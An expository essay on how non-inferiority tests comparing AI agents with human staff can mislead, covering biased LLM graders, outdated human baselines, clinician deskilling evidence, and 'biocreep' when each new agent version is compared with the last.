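
### Easy cases and scores that cannot move

The overall gap is an average of the gaps on each kind of claim, weighted by how common each kind is. If the agent matches the staff on four-fifths of claims and is 20 points worse on the hardest fifth, its overall gap is $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ points. It passes a test with a 5-point margin, although people with the hardest claims are much worse off.

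A sample with too few hard claims can make this worse. In the table, the staff and the agent are both wrong on 5% of easy claims, but on hard claims the staff are wrong 30% of the time and the agent 60%. When hard claims are a fifth of the total, the overall gap in error rates is 6 points. If they make up only a tenth of the sample, the measured gap falls to 3 points.

Evaluators sometimes remove the hard cases on purpose by keeping only those on which all experts agree. Kljajic and colleagues, who studied seizure detection in newborns, warn that this keeps the parts that are easier to label. In one set of recordings with three experts, requiring unanimity would discard 8.6% of the material. Because seizures are rare, that is nearly half of the roughly 18% in which at least one expert marked a seizure. The rule would discard a similar share in a second set.

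Scores can also lose information at the top or bottom of a scale. If reviewers grade decision letters from 1 to 5 and give a 5 to every letter without a factual mistake, a letter that explains the decision well gets the same score as one that barely explains it. If a test is so hard that the staff solve only 4% of the tasks, an agent that solves none is only 4 percentage points behind and passes a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin.

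### Rushed people and familiar questions

A hurried or poorly paid participant may guess. If caseworkers in a study decide a fifth of the claims at random, they get half of those wrong, and their error rate rises from 10% to 18%. An agent with a 16% error rate, which is truly 6 points worse, then appears 2 points better. The office might not notice, since guesses look like any other decisions.

An agent that has seen the test claims has the opposite kind of advantage, because its own score improves. In the table, the agent saw 30% of the claims and their answers during training. If it gets all of those right and 16% of the rest wrong, its measured error rate is 11.2%. Past claims are therefore risky test material if the office has published them or used them to adjust the agent.

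### Automated graders

Evaluators increasingly use a language model to grade the answers of people and agents, because careful review is expensive. Such a grader, usually called a judge, can be both too lenient and too strict. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) starts from an extreme case, a judge that accepts every answer and so gives every system a score of 100%. Less extreme judges still distort the score. If $q_1$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, then

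$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The judge in the table accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. The denominator is 0.6, so the measured gap is 0.6 of the true one. An evaluator can estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ by having people label a sample of the same answers, and can then correct the measured gap by dividing it by 0.6. This also makes the interval at least two-thirds wider.

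The usual correction for judge errors also works only if the judge is equally accurate on the agent's and the staff's work. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) distinguishes a judge with equal accuracy on both sides, which only rescales the gap, from one whose accuracy differs, which adds a bias that the correction doesn't remove. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones on both sides multiplies the gap by 0.85. In the table, the grader rejects 70% of the staff's mistakes but only 40% of the agent's, perhaps because the agent writes more persuasive explanations, and this moves the agent's measured score above the staff's. To detect this bias, people have to label samples from both sides.

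This bias is a particular problem for non-inferiority tests because the two sides usually have similar scores. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), even a modest bias left after correction can make the worse side look better when the two are nearly tied. The paper also recommends that evaluators justify using one set of human labels to correct the scores of several systems.

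A judge that gives consistent verdicts is not necessarily accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested judges that included leading models released up to April 2026. Two judges already in commercial use repeated their verdicts very reliably but had a severe *position bias*, so their verdicts depended on the order of the answers. An office that always showed the staff's answer first could get the same wrong result every time. Raw agreement was also misleading because, on a benchmark of conversations, it was 34 to 41 points higher than Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches due to chance.

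### A control that should fail

In a three-arm drug trial with a placebo group, the European Medicines Agency expects the old drug to beat the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. If it does, that result directly shows the trial's assay sensitivity. The FDA notes that the placebo group can be smaller than the others, which makes such a trial more acceptable to patients.

A placebo group also keeps assessors alert. When they know that every patient is receiving a drug that probably works, they may read blood pressure as normal, which narrows the measured gap between a good drug and a bad one. Similarly, reviewers who know that a batch of claims contains some bad decisions, but not which ones, cannot assume that every decision is competent.

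The easiest control to add to a study of an agent is a rule that takes no skill, such as approving every claim. If 70% of claims are valid, this rule is 20 points less accurate than the staff. When 10% of the reference answers are wrong at random, that gap also shrinks by a fifth, to 16 points. If the office set its margin at a quarter of the staff's advantage over the rule, the margin would shrink from 5 points to 4. The agent with a measured gap of 4.8 points would then correctly fail, since its true gap is 6 points. Measuring both gaps on the same claims cancels the effect of random labelling errors because the errors shrink both by the same proportion.

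But a no-skill rule is a crude control. A study that detects that a rule is 20 points worse than the staff may still miss that an agent is 6 points worse. The office can build a finer control by copying the staff's decisions and reversing a random 7.5% of them. The copies are then wrong on 16% of claims, the same rate as the agent in the table. If reviewers who don't know where each decision came from find a gap of 4.8 points instead of 6, the office has measured how much the study shrinks a real difference.

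Reversing decisions at random affects easy and hard claims alike, so this control cannot show whether a sample has too few hard ones. It is better to check this with novices or a deliberately weakened agent, such as an older model or one that sees only half of each file, because their mistakes probably cluster on the hard claims. If they do nearly as well as experienced staff, the sample is too easy.

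None of these controls would reveal that the agent had already seen the test claims. To check for that, the office needs claims that arrived after the developer finished training the agent. A much lower error rate on older claims than on new ones would be a warning sign.

### Hard cases, past performance and a plan

The office can also deliberately add hard claims whose answers it has established with special care. The agent in the table is 30 points worse on hard claims, and even 100 of them per side would show this gap, with an interval from about 17 to 43 points. The office needs a separate margin for these claims, because the gap shrinks again if they only count toward the overall average at their natural share. Similarly, the European Medicines Agency lets researchers in equivalence trials choose patients in whom a difference would be easier to see, even if doctors will later prescribe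 the drug more widely.

Without a third arm, the main evidence that a study could have detected a real difference is that the comparator performed as it had before. The FDA treats an unusually high or low cure rate on the old antibiotic as a sign that something about the trial was different. If audits put the staff's error rate at 10% and the study finds 18%, the participants may have been guessing. If it finds 4%, the claims were probably too easy. Two flaws can also hide each other, since rushed caseworkers given easy claims could still have a 10% error rate. The European agency therefore wants researchers to compare the mix of patients, departures from the protocol and missing data as well as the main result. The office's equivalents are the mix of claims and the time caseworkers spent on each.

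The agency also expects researchers to decide before the trial how they will assess assay sensitivity, and to report the assessment. Otherwise, an office that wants the agent to pass has more reason to look for flaws after a failure than after a pass. The plan could require that the staff's error rate fall between 8% and 12% and that the control with reversed decisions fail the test. If either condition is not met, the study is inconclusive, whatever the agent scored.

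### Testing the tests

Kljajic and colleagues applied the same idea to tests of expert-level performance. They compared the tests on simulated panels that included deliberately poor raters as controls that should fail. Real recordings could not show which tests work, because the only reference standard for them is expert opinion.

The researchers generated a probability of seizure for every moment of a recording. Simulated experts followed these probabilities with some random variation. Simulated non-experts marked too many seizures, marked too few, or erred in no consistent direction. Each panel had 30 raters, of whom 1 to 29 were experts. Seizures and normal activity were equally common in half of the panels, and normal activity was 25 times as common as seizures in the other half. Each rater took a turn as the candidate.

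The score is the share of raters the procedure classified correctly, with more weight on panels with more experts. A procedure that passed every rater would score 0.656.

| The candidate passes if | Score, seizures common | Score, seizures rare |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting it for each expert in turn does not lower the panel's agreement too much on average (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.991–0.993 | 0.964–0.987 |
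| The same, with a different measure of agreement (AC1) | 0.991–0.993 | 0.802–0.848 |
| The substitution works for most experts | 0.849–0.882 | 0.853–0.926 |
| The substitution works for every expert | 0.746–0.765 | 0.731–0.817 |
| The substitution works for at least one expert | 0.658–0.662 | 0.658 |
| It agrees with the majority about as well as the experts agree with one another | 0.854–0.884 | 0.842–0.854 |
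| It stays within the widest gap between experts | 0.660 | 0.658–0.690 |

Requiring a match with only one expert was about as uninformative as using the widest gap. When the requirement was to match every expert, all the non-experts failed, but so did too many of the experts.

The choice of agreement measure can leave a study without assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real difference. When normal activity was more than about ten times as common as seizures, one such measure, AC1, stayed above 0.9 even for a rater who missed every seizure. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance differently, fell to about zero for such a rater.

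The 2019 detector failed the best procedure because it may have lowered the panel's agreement by as much as 0.176, and the procedure allowed a drop of only 0.077. It still passed the comparison with the majority.

The simulation's non-experts were poor by design, so a procedure's high score does not show that it would catch a candidate only slightly worse than the experts, which is the usual problem in non-inferiority testing. Robert Hogan, one of the researchers, also led an earlier paper that used a version of the winning procedure to support a claim of expert-level detection. The code is public, so others can check whether the ranking of procedures holds for different kinds of raters.

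Another weakness of substitution is that it averages the candidate's disagreements with those among the remaining experts. On a panel of $k$ raters, only $2/k$ of the pairs include the candidate. If the candidate agrees with each colleague 6 points less often than they agree with one another, the panel's average agreement falls by 4 points with three raters but only 1.2 points with ten. *SIFTING* (2026) uses a substitution test for a language-model system that stages lung tumours from written reports, and sets a tight margin of 0.5%. If that means half a point of simple agreement, the margin allows the system to agree with each colleague 0.75 points less often on a panel of three, and 2.5 points less often on a panel of ten.

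## Does the human baseline stay the same?

A well-run study can still mislead if its figure for human performance is out of date. Suppose an audit three years ago found the caseworkers wrong on 10% of claims, and the office now compares its agent with that 10% instead of testing its staff again. The office is relying on the *constancy assumption*, that the comparator (here, the caseworkers) performs the same in current use as it did when its benefit was measured.

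The FDA illustrates the risk with ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs. Trials repeatedly showed that these drugs reduce deaths from heart failure when doctors add them to diuretics and, often, digoxin. Beta blockers and spironolactone have since become standard treatment too, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still save as many lives when added to those. If they save fewer, M1 is smaller than the old trials suggest, and a new drug that does nothing could pass a test whose margin is based on those trials.

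The caseworkers' M1 can shrink in the same way without their work getting any worse. If they are wrong on 10% of claims and 70% of claims are valid, they are 20 points more accurate than a policy of approving everything. If the office then installs software that rejects obviously invalid claims before anyone reads them, 85% of the remaining claims might be valid. Caseworkers who are still wrong on 10% would then be only 5 points more accurate than approving everything. A 5-point margin would allow the loss of their entire contribution, compared with a quarter of it before.

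With people, the assumption fails mainly because evaluators reuse an old baseline, measure people in a test that differs from their daily work, or measure them after the agent has already changed how they work.

### Old records and driverless cars

Suppose a simpler application form has cut the caseworkers' error rate from 10% to 7% since the audit. An agent that is wrong on 11.5% of claims looks 1.5 points worse than the caseworkers if the audit is the baseline, but it is really 4.5 points worse. A study of 1,000 claims could not rule out a gap of 5 points.

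Driverless cars are the best-known example of comparing AI with historical human rates. Companies compare their own crashes per mile with a human rate that they calculate from police reports and official mileage estimates, and they seldom assign trips at random to a person or a machine. The FDA wants old and new drug trials to match in their patients, accompanying treatments and definitions of outcomes. For cars, the equivalents are the roads, the vehicles and the definition of a crash.

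Human crash records are incomplete. Blincoe and colleagues (2023), in a report for the US road safety agency, estimated that about 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Operators of driverless cars have to report crashes to the agency, including many that human drivers would settle privately. Suppose police records show 2 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and a driverless fleet has 2.4, which is 20% more. If the police records miss 32% of injury crashes, the actual human rate is $2/0.68 \approx 2.9$, and the fleet's rate is 18% lower.

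The human baseline also depends on the type of road, because city streets have more crashes per mile than motorways. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with human benchmarks. The cars had carried passengers on ordinary streets in four American cities, so the researchers removed motorway driving from the human figures and weighted the rest towards the areas where the cars drove. Crashes with a serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent than in the benchmark, with an interval from 39% to 99%, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent.

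The main objections are that the researchers work for Waymo, that a national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit these cities, and that the human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, whom the British "careful and competent" standard excludes. The correction for unreported crashes does not explain the result, because the reduction for injuries of any severity was roughly 80% with the correction and would still be about 70% without it. The objection about drunk drivers is harder to answer from crash records, which cover everyone on the road.

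Insurance claims provide a partial check because they do not depend on police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human-driven cars. Compared with only recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment, the reduction was 90%.

Deaths are still too rare for either approach to show much about them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the human one. The human rate also changes. American road deaths per 100 million miles rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.34 in 2020, so the 2019 rate would have been about 17% too low as a benchmark for 2020.

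### The laboratory and the clinic

A new measurement can also be wrong if people behave differently when they are being tested. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) gave radiologists at one American hospital the same 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in two settings. Over nine months, the researchers slipped them into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, where cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours.

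The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily work and 12% in the session. They also raised fewer false alarms in daily work (20% against 27%), but that difference was not significant. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work. Evans and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the rarity of cancer in daily work, because people become less willing to report a target they seldom see. They acknowledge that the two settings also differed in other ways.

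The result of a non-inferiority test could depend on the setting in which the radiologists are measured. An agent that caught 80% of these cancers would be 10 percentage points ahead of the radiologists in daily work and 8 points behind them in the session.

An earlier study, *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), found the opposite. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. On average they had done significantly better in the clinic, and their results had varied less there. If a laboratory study exaggerates the differences between experts, a margin based on human disagreement will be too wide.

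Radiologists may also be more likely to flag a possible cancer in a laboratory study than in practice. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers who could recall as many women as they liked recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of them, compared with about 10% at a first screening in Australian practice. The paper suggests that the rates were higher because the readers knew that no patient would be affected, may have expected more cancers than usual, and did not have the women's histories or earlier images.

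Since the error can go either way, an evaluator cannot apply a standard correction to laboratory results. Evans and colleagues used a better method, which they propose as a routine audit. A benefits office could add claims with known answers to its caseworkers' ordinary queue, at a rate too low for anyone to notice, and score those decisions.

### Loss of skill

The third kind of failure happens when the agent changes the people it is compared with. The main evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The program was then active on some days and inactive on others. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth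 that can become cancerous, in the three months before the program was introduced and the three months after.

| Period and method | Examinations with an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, program off | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, program on | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without the program, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The drop was about as large after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

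In the table, the program's result depends on the baseline. Doctors using it found adenomas 3.0 percentage points more often than doctors working without it in the same months (interval roughly −1.5 to 7.5), but 3.1 points less often than the same doctors had before it arrived (roughly −7.5 to 1.4). With a 5-point margin, examinations with the program would pass as non-inferior to the first baseline but not to the second. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same concern about earlier randomised trials, in which some of the program's apparent benefit may have come from a weakened control group.

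In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, offered other explanations for the drop. He pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

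The study has other weaknesses. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they were highest at the start, which could be partly a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Replying to letters about the study, the researchers called their work hypothesis-generating. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the program is absent or wrong.

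Later studies have not found the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a similar program, while they used it, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the program, 26.7% with it, and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5%, and 36.3%.

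None of the changes from the first phase to the last was significant, but that does not show that skill was preserved. For the experienced doctors, a simple calculation gives an interval for the change from a loss of about 4.9 points to a gain of 2.7. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also note that they tested doctors after the program was gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the Polish effect may be real but temporary.

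The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Detection without the program did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the program. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years for unrelated reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

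The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. On this evidence, a loss of several points is possible, and evaluators should check for it rather than assume it.

### People who will not work without AI

Evaluators may also struggle to find people who will work unaided. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimates that 33–46% of the online workers hired for the study to summarise medical abstracts used a language model. An evaluator who used such summaries as a human baseline would partly be comparing one model with another.

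METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had trouble measuring how software developers perform without AI because developers became reluctant to give it up. In an experiment published in 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR then began a larger experiment, but in February 2026 it announced that it would change the design. Some developers had refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR's raw estimates were that AI saved 18% of the time for developers from the first experiment and 4% for new recruits, though both intervals included no saving. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones where AI helped most.

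The same selection would bias a human baseline. If people offer only tasks they are happy to do alone, an evaluator measures them on the tasks they do best, and an agent may unfairly fail the non-inferiority test.

When caseworkers secretly use AI, they hide a difference between the groups, just as an agent does when it passes some of its claims to caseworkers. If the agent under test makes a third of the "human" decisions, a 6-point gap shrinks to 4. The European Medicines Agency addresses a similar problem in drug trials. It says that when patients switch to the other group's drug, researchers should not simply count their results as if they had never switched.

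Supervision can stop caseworkers from secretly using an AI assistant, but if they normally use one, unaided work is still unrealistic. An unaided baseline would only measure how well the office could perform if its systems failed.

### Changes in the agent and its cases

The agent can change too. A company may replace the model behind an agent without changing the product's name, and an office that tested the old version has no result for the new one. The office needs to record the model version, instructions and tools it tested, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

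An unchanged agent can also fall further behind the staff because the claims change. The agent in the previous section trailed the staff by 3 points when a tenth of claims were hard and by 6 when a fifth were. A recession or a new law could raise the share of hard claims after the office has run its test, and the gap would widen even if the agent and the staff were both as good as before on each kind of claim.

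Applicants may adapt too. For example, they or their advisers might learn that the agent rarely questions a certain description of an illness, and start using that description. They have more reason to look for a weakness in the agent than in one caseworker, because the agent's weakness would affect every claim. Claims filed before the agent was introduced cannot show this adaptation, because nobody was writing for the agent then.

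### A test without correct answers

Checking for these changes usually means reviewing new decisions by hand. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-inferiority test that doesn't require the correct answers for the new cases. The test compares a program's estimated accuracy on those cases with its estimated accuracy on the original test data, and the margin is the largest acceptable drop in accuracy.

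1. The developer takes labelled cases that played no part in training or testing and records measures of the program's confidence on each, such as the probability it gives its chosen answer.
2. From these, a simple statistical model learns to predict how likely the program is to be right.
3. The model makes this prediction for every case in the original test and every new case. The average for each set is an estimate of accuracy.
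4. A one-sided test checks whether the average for the new cases could be lower by the margin or more. The answer is either "suitable" or "inconclusive".

Pouget and colleagues tried the method on satellite images, online comments and pictures of cells. On the satellite images they ran nearly 29,000 experiments with a margin of zero. Accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points in about 8,400 of them, and the method did not rate the program suitable in any of these. It made some mistakes when the drop was smaller.

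The method depends on the predictions staying accurate on the new cases, which is hard to check without correct answers. Suppose the program's predicted and actual accuracy on the original test are both 90%. On the new claims, its predicted accuracy is 88% but its actual accuracy is 83%. With a 5-point margin, the program passes because its predicted drop is 2 points, although its actual drop is 7.

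A small labelled sample of new cases can correct this. If $\Delta_{\text{test}}$ and $\Delta_u$ are the amounts by which the predictions exceed actual accuracy on the original test and the new cases, the adjusted margin is

$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_u$$

In the example, $m' = 5 + 0 - 5 = 0$. No drop in predicted accuracy is allowed, so the program no longer passes. Pouget and colleagues did not apply the correction in their main experiments because a labelled sample may be unavailable or unrepresentative.

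Even with good predictions, the method covers only one kind of change, in which different cases arrive but the right answer to each case stays the same. If a new law makes some claimants eligible, the agent may refuse them as confidently as before. The method also assumes that the new cases are representative and that nobody is trying to fool it, so it doesn't cover claimants who adapt to the agent. It measures average accuracy, so a drop confined to a small group can go unnoticed. It also needs the agent's confidence scores, which not every supplier provides.

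The method also doesn't measure how staff perform, since it compares the agent only with its own earlier results. If the staff have improved by 3 points since the original test, an agent that has kept its accuracy has lost 3 points relative to them. An office could use the method as an early warning between proper comparisons, but not in place of them.

### Keeping the baseline current

The best protection against a changing human baseline is to test people and the agent at the same time on the same cases. Both then face the same law, claimants and mix of easy and hard claims, so the office can compare them without assuming that human performance has stayed the same.

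When a decision affects what happens next, as when a caseworker phones a claimant, the agent and a person can't practically both decide the same case. The office can instead assign each case at random to one or the other. Without random assignment, the office might send difficult claims to its staff and easy ones to the agent, which would make the agent look better than it is.

To keep the comparison going after the agent takes over, the office can permanently reserve a random share of claims for people. If it handles 40,000 claims a year and reserves 5%, its staff will decide 2,000. With a 10% error rate on both sides, about 760 claims per group are enough to test a 5-point margin, so the office could repeat the test roughly every five months. If the agent also decides the reserved claims, without its decisions taking effect, the office gets a paired comparison and needs fewer claims. Claimants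 in the reserved share may get worse or better decisions than the others, and the office should stop or shrink the scheme if the difference becomes clear.

The share of claims reserved for people shows how well they perform now, which may be worse than before the agent arrived. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did nearly half of their examinations without the program. Staff who decide 5% of claims get much less practice. To notice a decline, the office needs a fixed set of claims with known answers, collected before the agent was introduced, to add to the caseworkers' queue from time to time. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods of work with it switched off.

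Current staff are the right comparator for deciding whether to keep the agent or return the work to people, but deciding whether the agent has made claimants worse off means comparing it with staff as they were before it was introduced.

Sometimes an office has only an old baseline. The European Medicines Agency says that researchers who expect the constancy assumption to fail, but still consider the trial acceptable, should set a stricter margin to compensate. If the old audit found the staff wrong on 10% of claims and the office thinks they may now be wrong on only 8%, a tolerance of 5 points above today's error rate is only 3 points above the old one. The agent whose interval reached 3.8 points would pass with the original 5-point margin and fail with the adjusted 3-point margin.

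Such an adjustment works only when the office can plausibly limit how large the change could be. An office whose staff have worked alongside an agent for years probably cannot do this, so it would have to measure their performance again before comparing anything with it.

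## What happens when each new agent is compared with the last one?

Suppose a benefits office tests its first agent against caseworkers who are wrong on 10% of claims, with a non-inferiority margin of 3 percentage points. The agent passes and the office installs it. A year later the supplier offers a new version. Most of the caseworkers have moved to other jobs, so the office tests the new version against the installed agent, and does the same for each later version. If each version's true error rate is 2 points higher than that of the one it replaces, each is within the margin and should pass.

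| System | True error rate | Points worse than the one before | Points worse than the staff | Staff's contribution still left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 10% | | | 100% |
| First agent | 12% | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| Second agent | 14% | 2 | 4 | 80% |
| Third agent | 16% | 2 | 6 | 70% |
| Fourth agent | 18% | 2 | 8 | 60% |
| Fifth agent | 20% | 2 | 10 | 50% |

The last column is again based on the assumption that 70% of claims are valid, so the staff are 20 points more accurate than a clerk who approves every claim. After ten replacements, the agent would be no more accurate than that clerk.

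Drug researchers call this gradual decline *biocreep*. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, also mention "technocreep", the same problem in medical devices.

Each test in this chain correctly shows that the new version is less than 3 points worse than its predecessor, but the losses add up. If each of $k$ replacements may lose up to $M$, the total loss may approach $kM$. Margins that preserve a share of a drug's benefit compound in a similar way. If each new drug has to keep only half of its predecessor's effect, five generations could leave $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%, of the original effect.

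Larger tests make the decline more likely. With 50,000 claims per group, about 96% of such chains would pass all five tests. With 1,000 per group, each version has only about a one-in-ten chance of passing, but a supplier that keeps submitting similar versions will still get some through.

### How often it happens with drugs

Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, blames biocreep on wide margins. In a trial with 300 patients and a 15-point margin, an antibiotic whose true cure rate is 10 percentage points below the old one's has an 18% chance of passing. He warns that after two or three generations of such trials, ineffective drugs could reach the market.

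One example is a series of antifungal drugs for patients with fever and too few white blood cells. The first was approved in the 1970s on trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. The second had the same success rate as the first, 49%. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, against 30.1% for the second drug, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −12 to −0.1 points. Voriconazole would have passed a non-inferiority test with a 15-point margin and could then have become the comparator for a fourth drug. Effectiveness could have declined along the chain in this way, but an FDA advisory committee judged the evidence for voriconazole inadequate in 2001.

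Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of 11 trials to see how often biocreep would happen. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and untreated patients had 1.5 times as many events, such as deaths, as treated ones. In each of the next ten trials, a new drug had to show that it preserved at least half of the current comparator's effect. They varied the quality of the new drugs and ran 1,000 chains for each set of assumptions. They called a drug ineffective if untreated patients had at most 1.1 times as many events as patients taking it.

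When each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial, biocreep was rare. In a typical setting with small trials, 0.6% of chains approved an ineffective drug, and in the worst setting 6% did. The rates rose when the constancy assumption failed. If the share of patients who could benefit from these drugs shrank steadily, up to 16.3% of chains approved an ineffective drug, and larger trials lowered this only to about 10%. The rate was highest, at up to 48%, when the analysis ignored the uncertainty in the old drug's estimated effect.

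In one variation, which resembles the benefits office's problem, the researchers drew new drugs that were on average slightly worse than the current comparator, while the share of patients who could benefit shrank, as before. In one such setting, an ineffective drug was approved in 23.3% of chains. This happened in no chains when the average quality of new drugs stayed fixed instead of falling with the comparator's.

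Two features of the simulation kept biocreep rare. A new drug became the comparator only if its estimated effect was larger than the current comparator's, and the analysis of each trial included the uncertainty from all earlier trials, which made later drugs harder to approve. An office has neither protection if it installs any agent that passes and reuses the same 3-point margin each time.

The first trial also matters, because every later estimate depends on it. Chains that ended with an ineffective drug had usually started with a trial that overestimated the original drug's effect. Poorly run trials add to the risk. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of a false pass can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%.

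A later simulation, *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015), reached a more pessimistic conclusion by counting a new drug as harmful if it loses more than a set share of the comparator's effect, even if it still beats a placebo. By that standard, the risk of bio-creep can be great even when the constancy assumption holds. The standard is more relevant to an office that wants to keep most of what its caseworkers contributed.

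Evidence from real drug approvals is reassuring but limited. *New Drug Approval* (2010), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined 175 applications for new drugs. The FDA had approved 18 of them on the basis of non-inferiority trials, mostly with margins between 5 and 20 points. FDA officials told GAO that later trials would most likely keep the original comparator unless the newer drug had proved superior, although some comparators had themselves been approved by comparison with another drug. FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010) presented the report as finding no evidence of biocreep, but GAO explains that trials without a placebo group cannot show whether biocreep has occurred.

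Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated how well the margins of 174 real trials filter out worse treatments. If 69% of new treatments were truly worse than the old ones, about 52% of those that passed would still be worse. If half were worse, 36% of those that passed would be. The trials remove only some of the worse treatments, so the share that remains depends heavily on what companies submit. Of the 182 comparisons that Aberegg and colleagues reviewed, 28 significantly favoured the new treatment and 22 the old one, which does not suggest a general decline.

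### Software updates as a sequence of tests

A software company can change its product far more often than a drug company can. In 2019 the FDA proposed that makers of medical software could agree a plan for future changes in advance and then make them without a new review each time. The proposal did not specify which tests a change would have to pass. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, compared several possible policies. (Emerson also worked on the drug simulations.)

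In one model, a developer proposes a new version at regular intervals, and the version in use collects cases with known answers. After each interval, an approval policy either approves one of the waiting versions or keeps the current one. The developer can see earlier results and may propose any version, including a worse one.

A version is acceptable if no measure of performance is worse by more than its margin and at least one is better. For a current version $f$ and a new version $f'$, with measures $m_k$ such as sensitivity and specificity, and margins $\epsilon_k$, the conditions are

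$$m_k(f') \geq m_k(f) - \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

This is stricter than a non-inferiority test, but it does not prevent biocreep. Suppose both margins are 5 points. The second version loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity. The third then gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 points of specificity. Each is acceptable compared with its predecessor, but the third version is 1.25 points worse than the first on both measures.

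The researchers compared four policies for applying the rule, along with the two extremes of approving everything and never updating:

- *Baseline* compares each new version with the first one.
- *Reset* compares it with the version now in use.
- *BAC*, for "bad approval count", compares it with every version approved so far. It limits the expected number of bad approvals, meaning approvals of a version that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved one.
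- *BABR*, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes the same comparisons but tolerates more bad approvals after real progress.

BAC tests a new version against the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Each round of tests uses part of an allowance for errors, and the policy recovers that part after a fixed number of intervals. BABR enlarges the allowance whenever an approved version proves superior to the current *benchmark*, and that version then becomes the new benchmark. It counts benchmarks instead of approvals because a developer could otherwise gain extra allowance by alternating between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

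The researchers repeated each simulation 50 times, with a 5-point margin for both sensitivity and specificity. BAC and BABR had an error allowance of 0.2 over a window of 15 intervals. The table gives sensitivity, and the results for specificity were similar.

| Policy | Versions slowly get worse: final sensitivity | Versions rise and fall: final sensitivity | Large improvements: average over the run |
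|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
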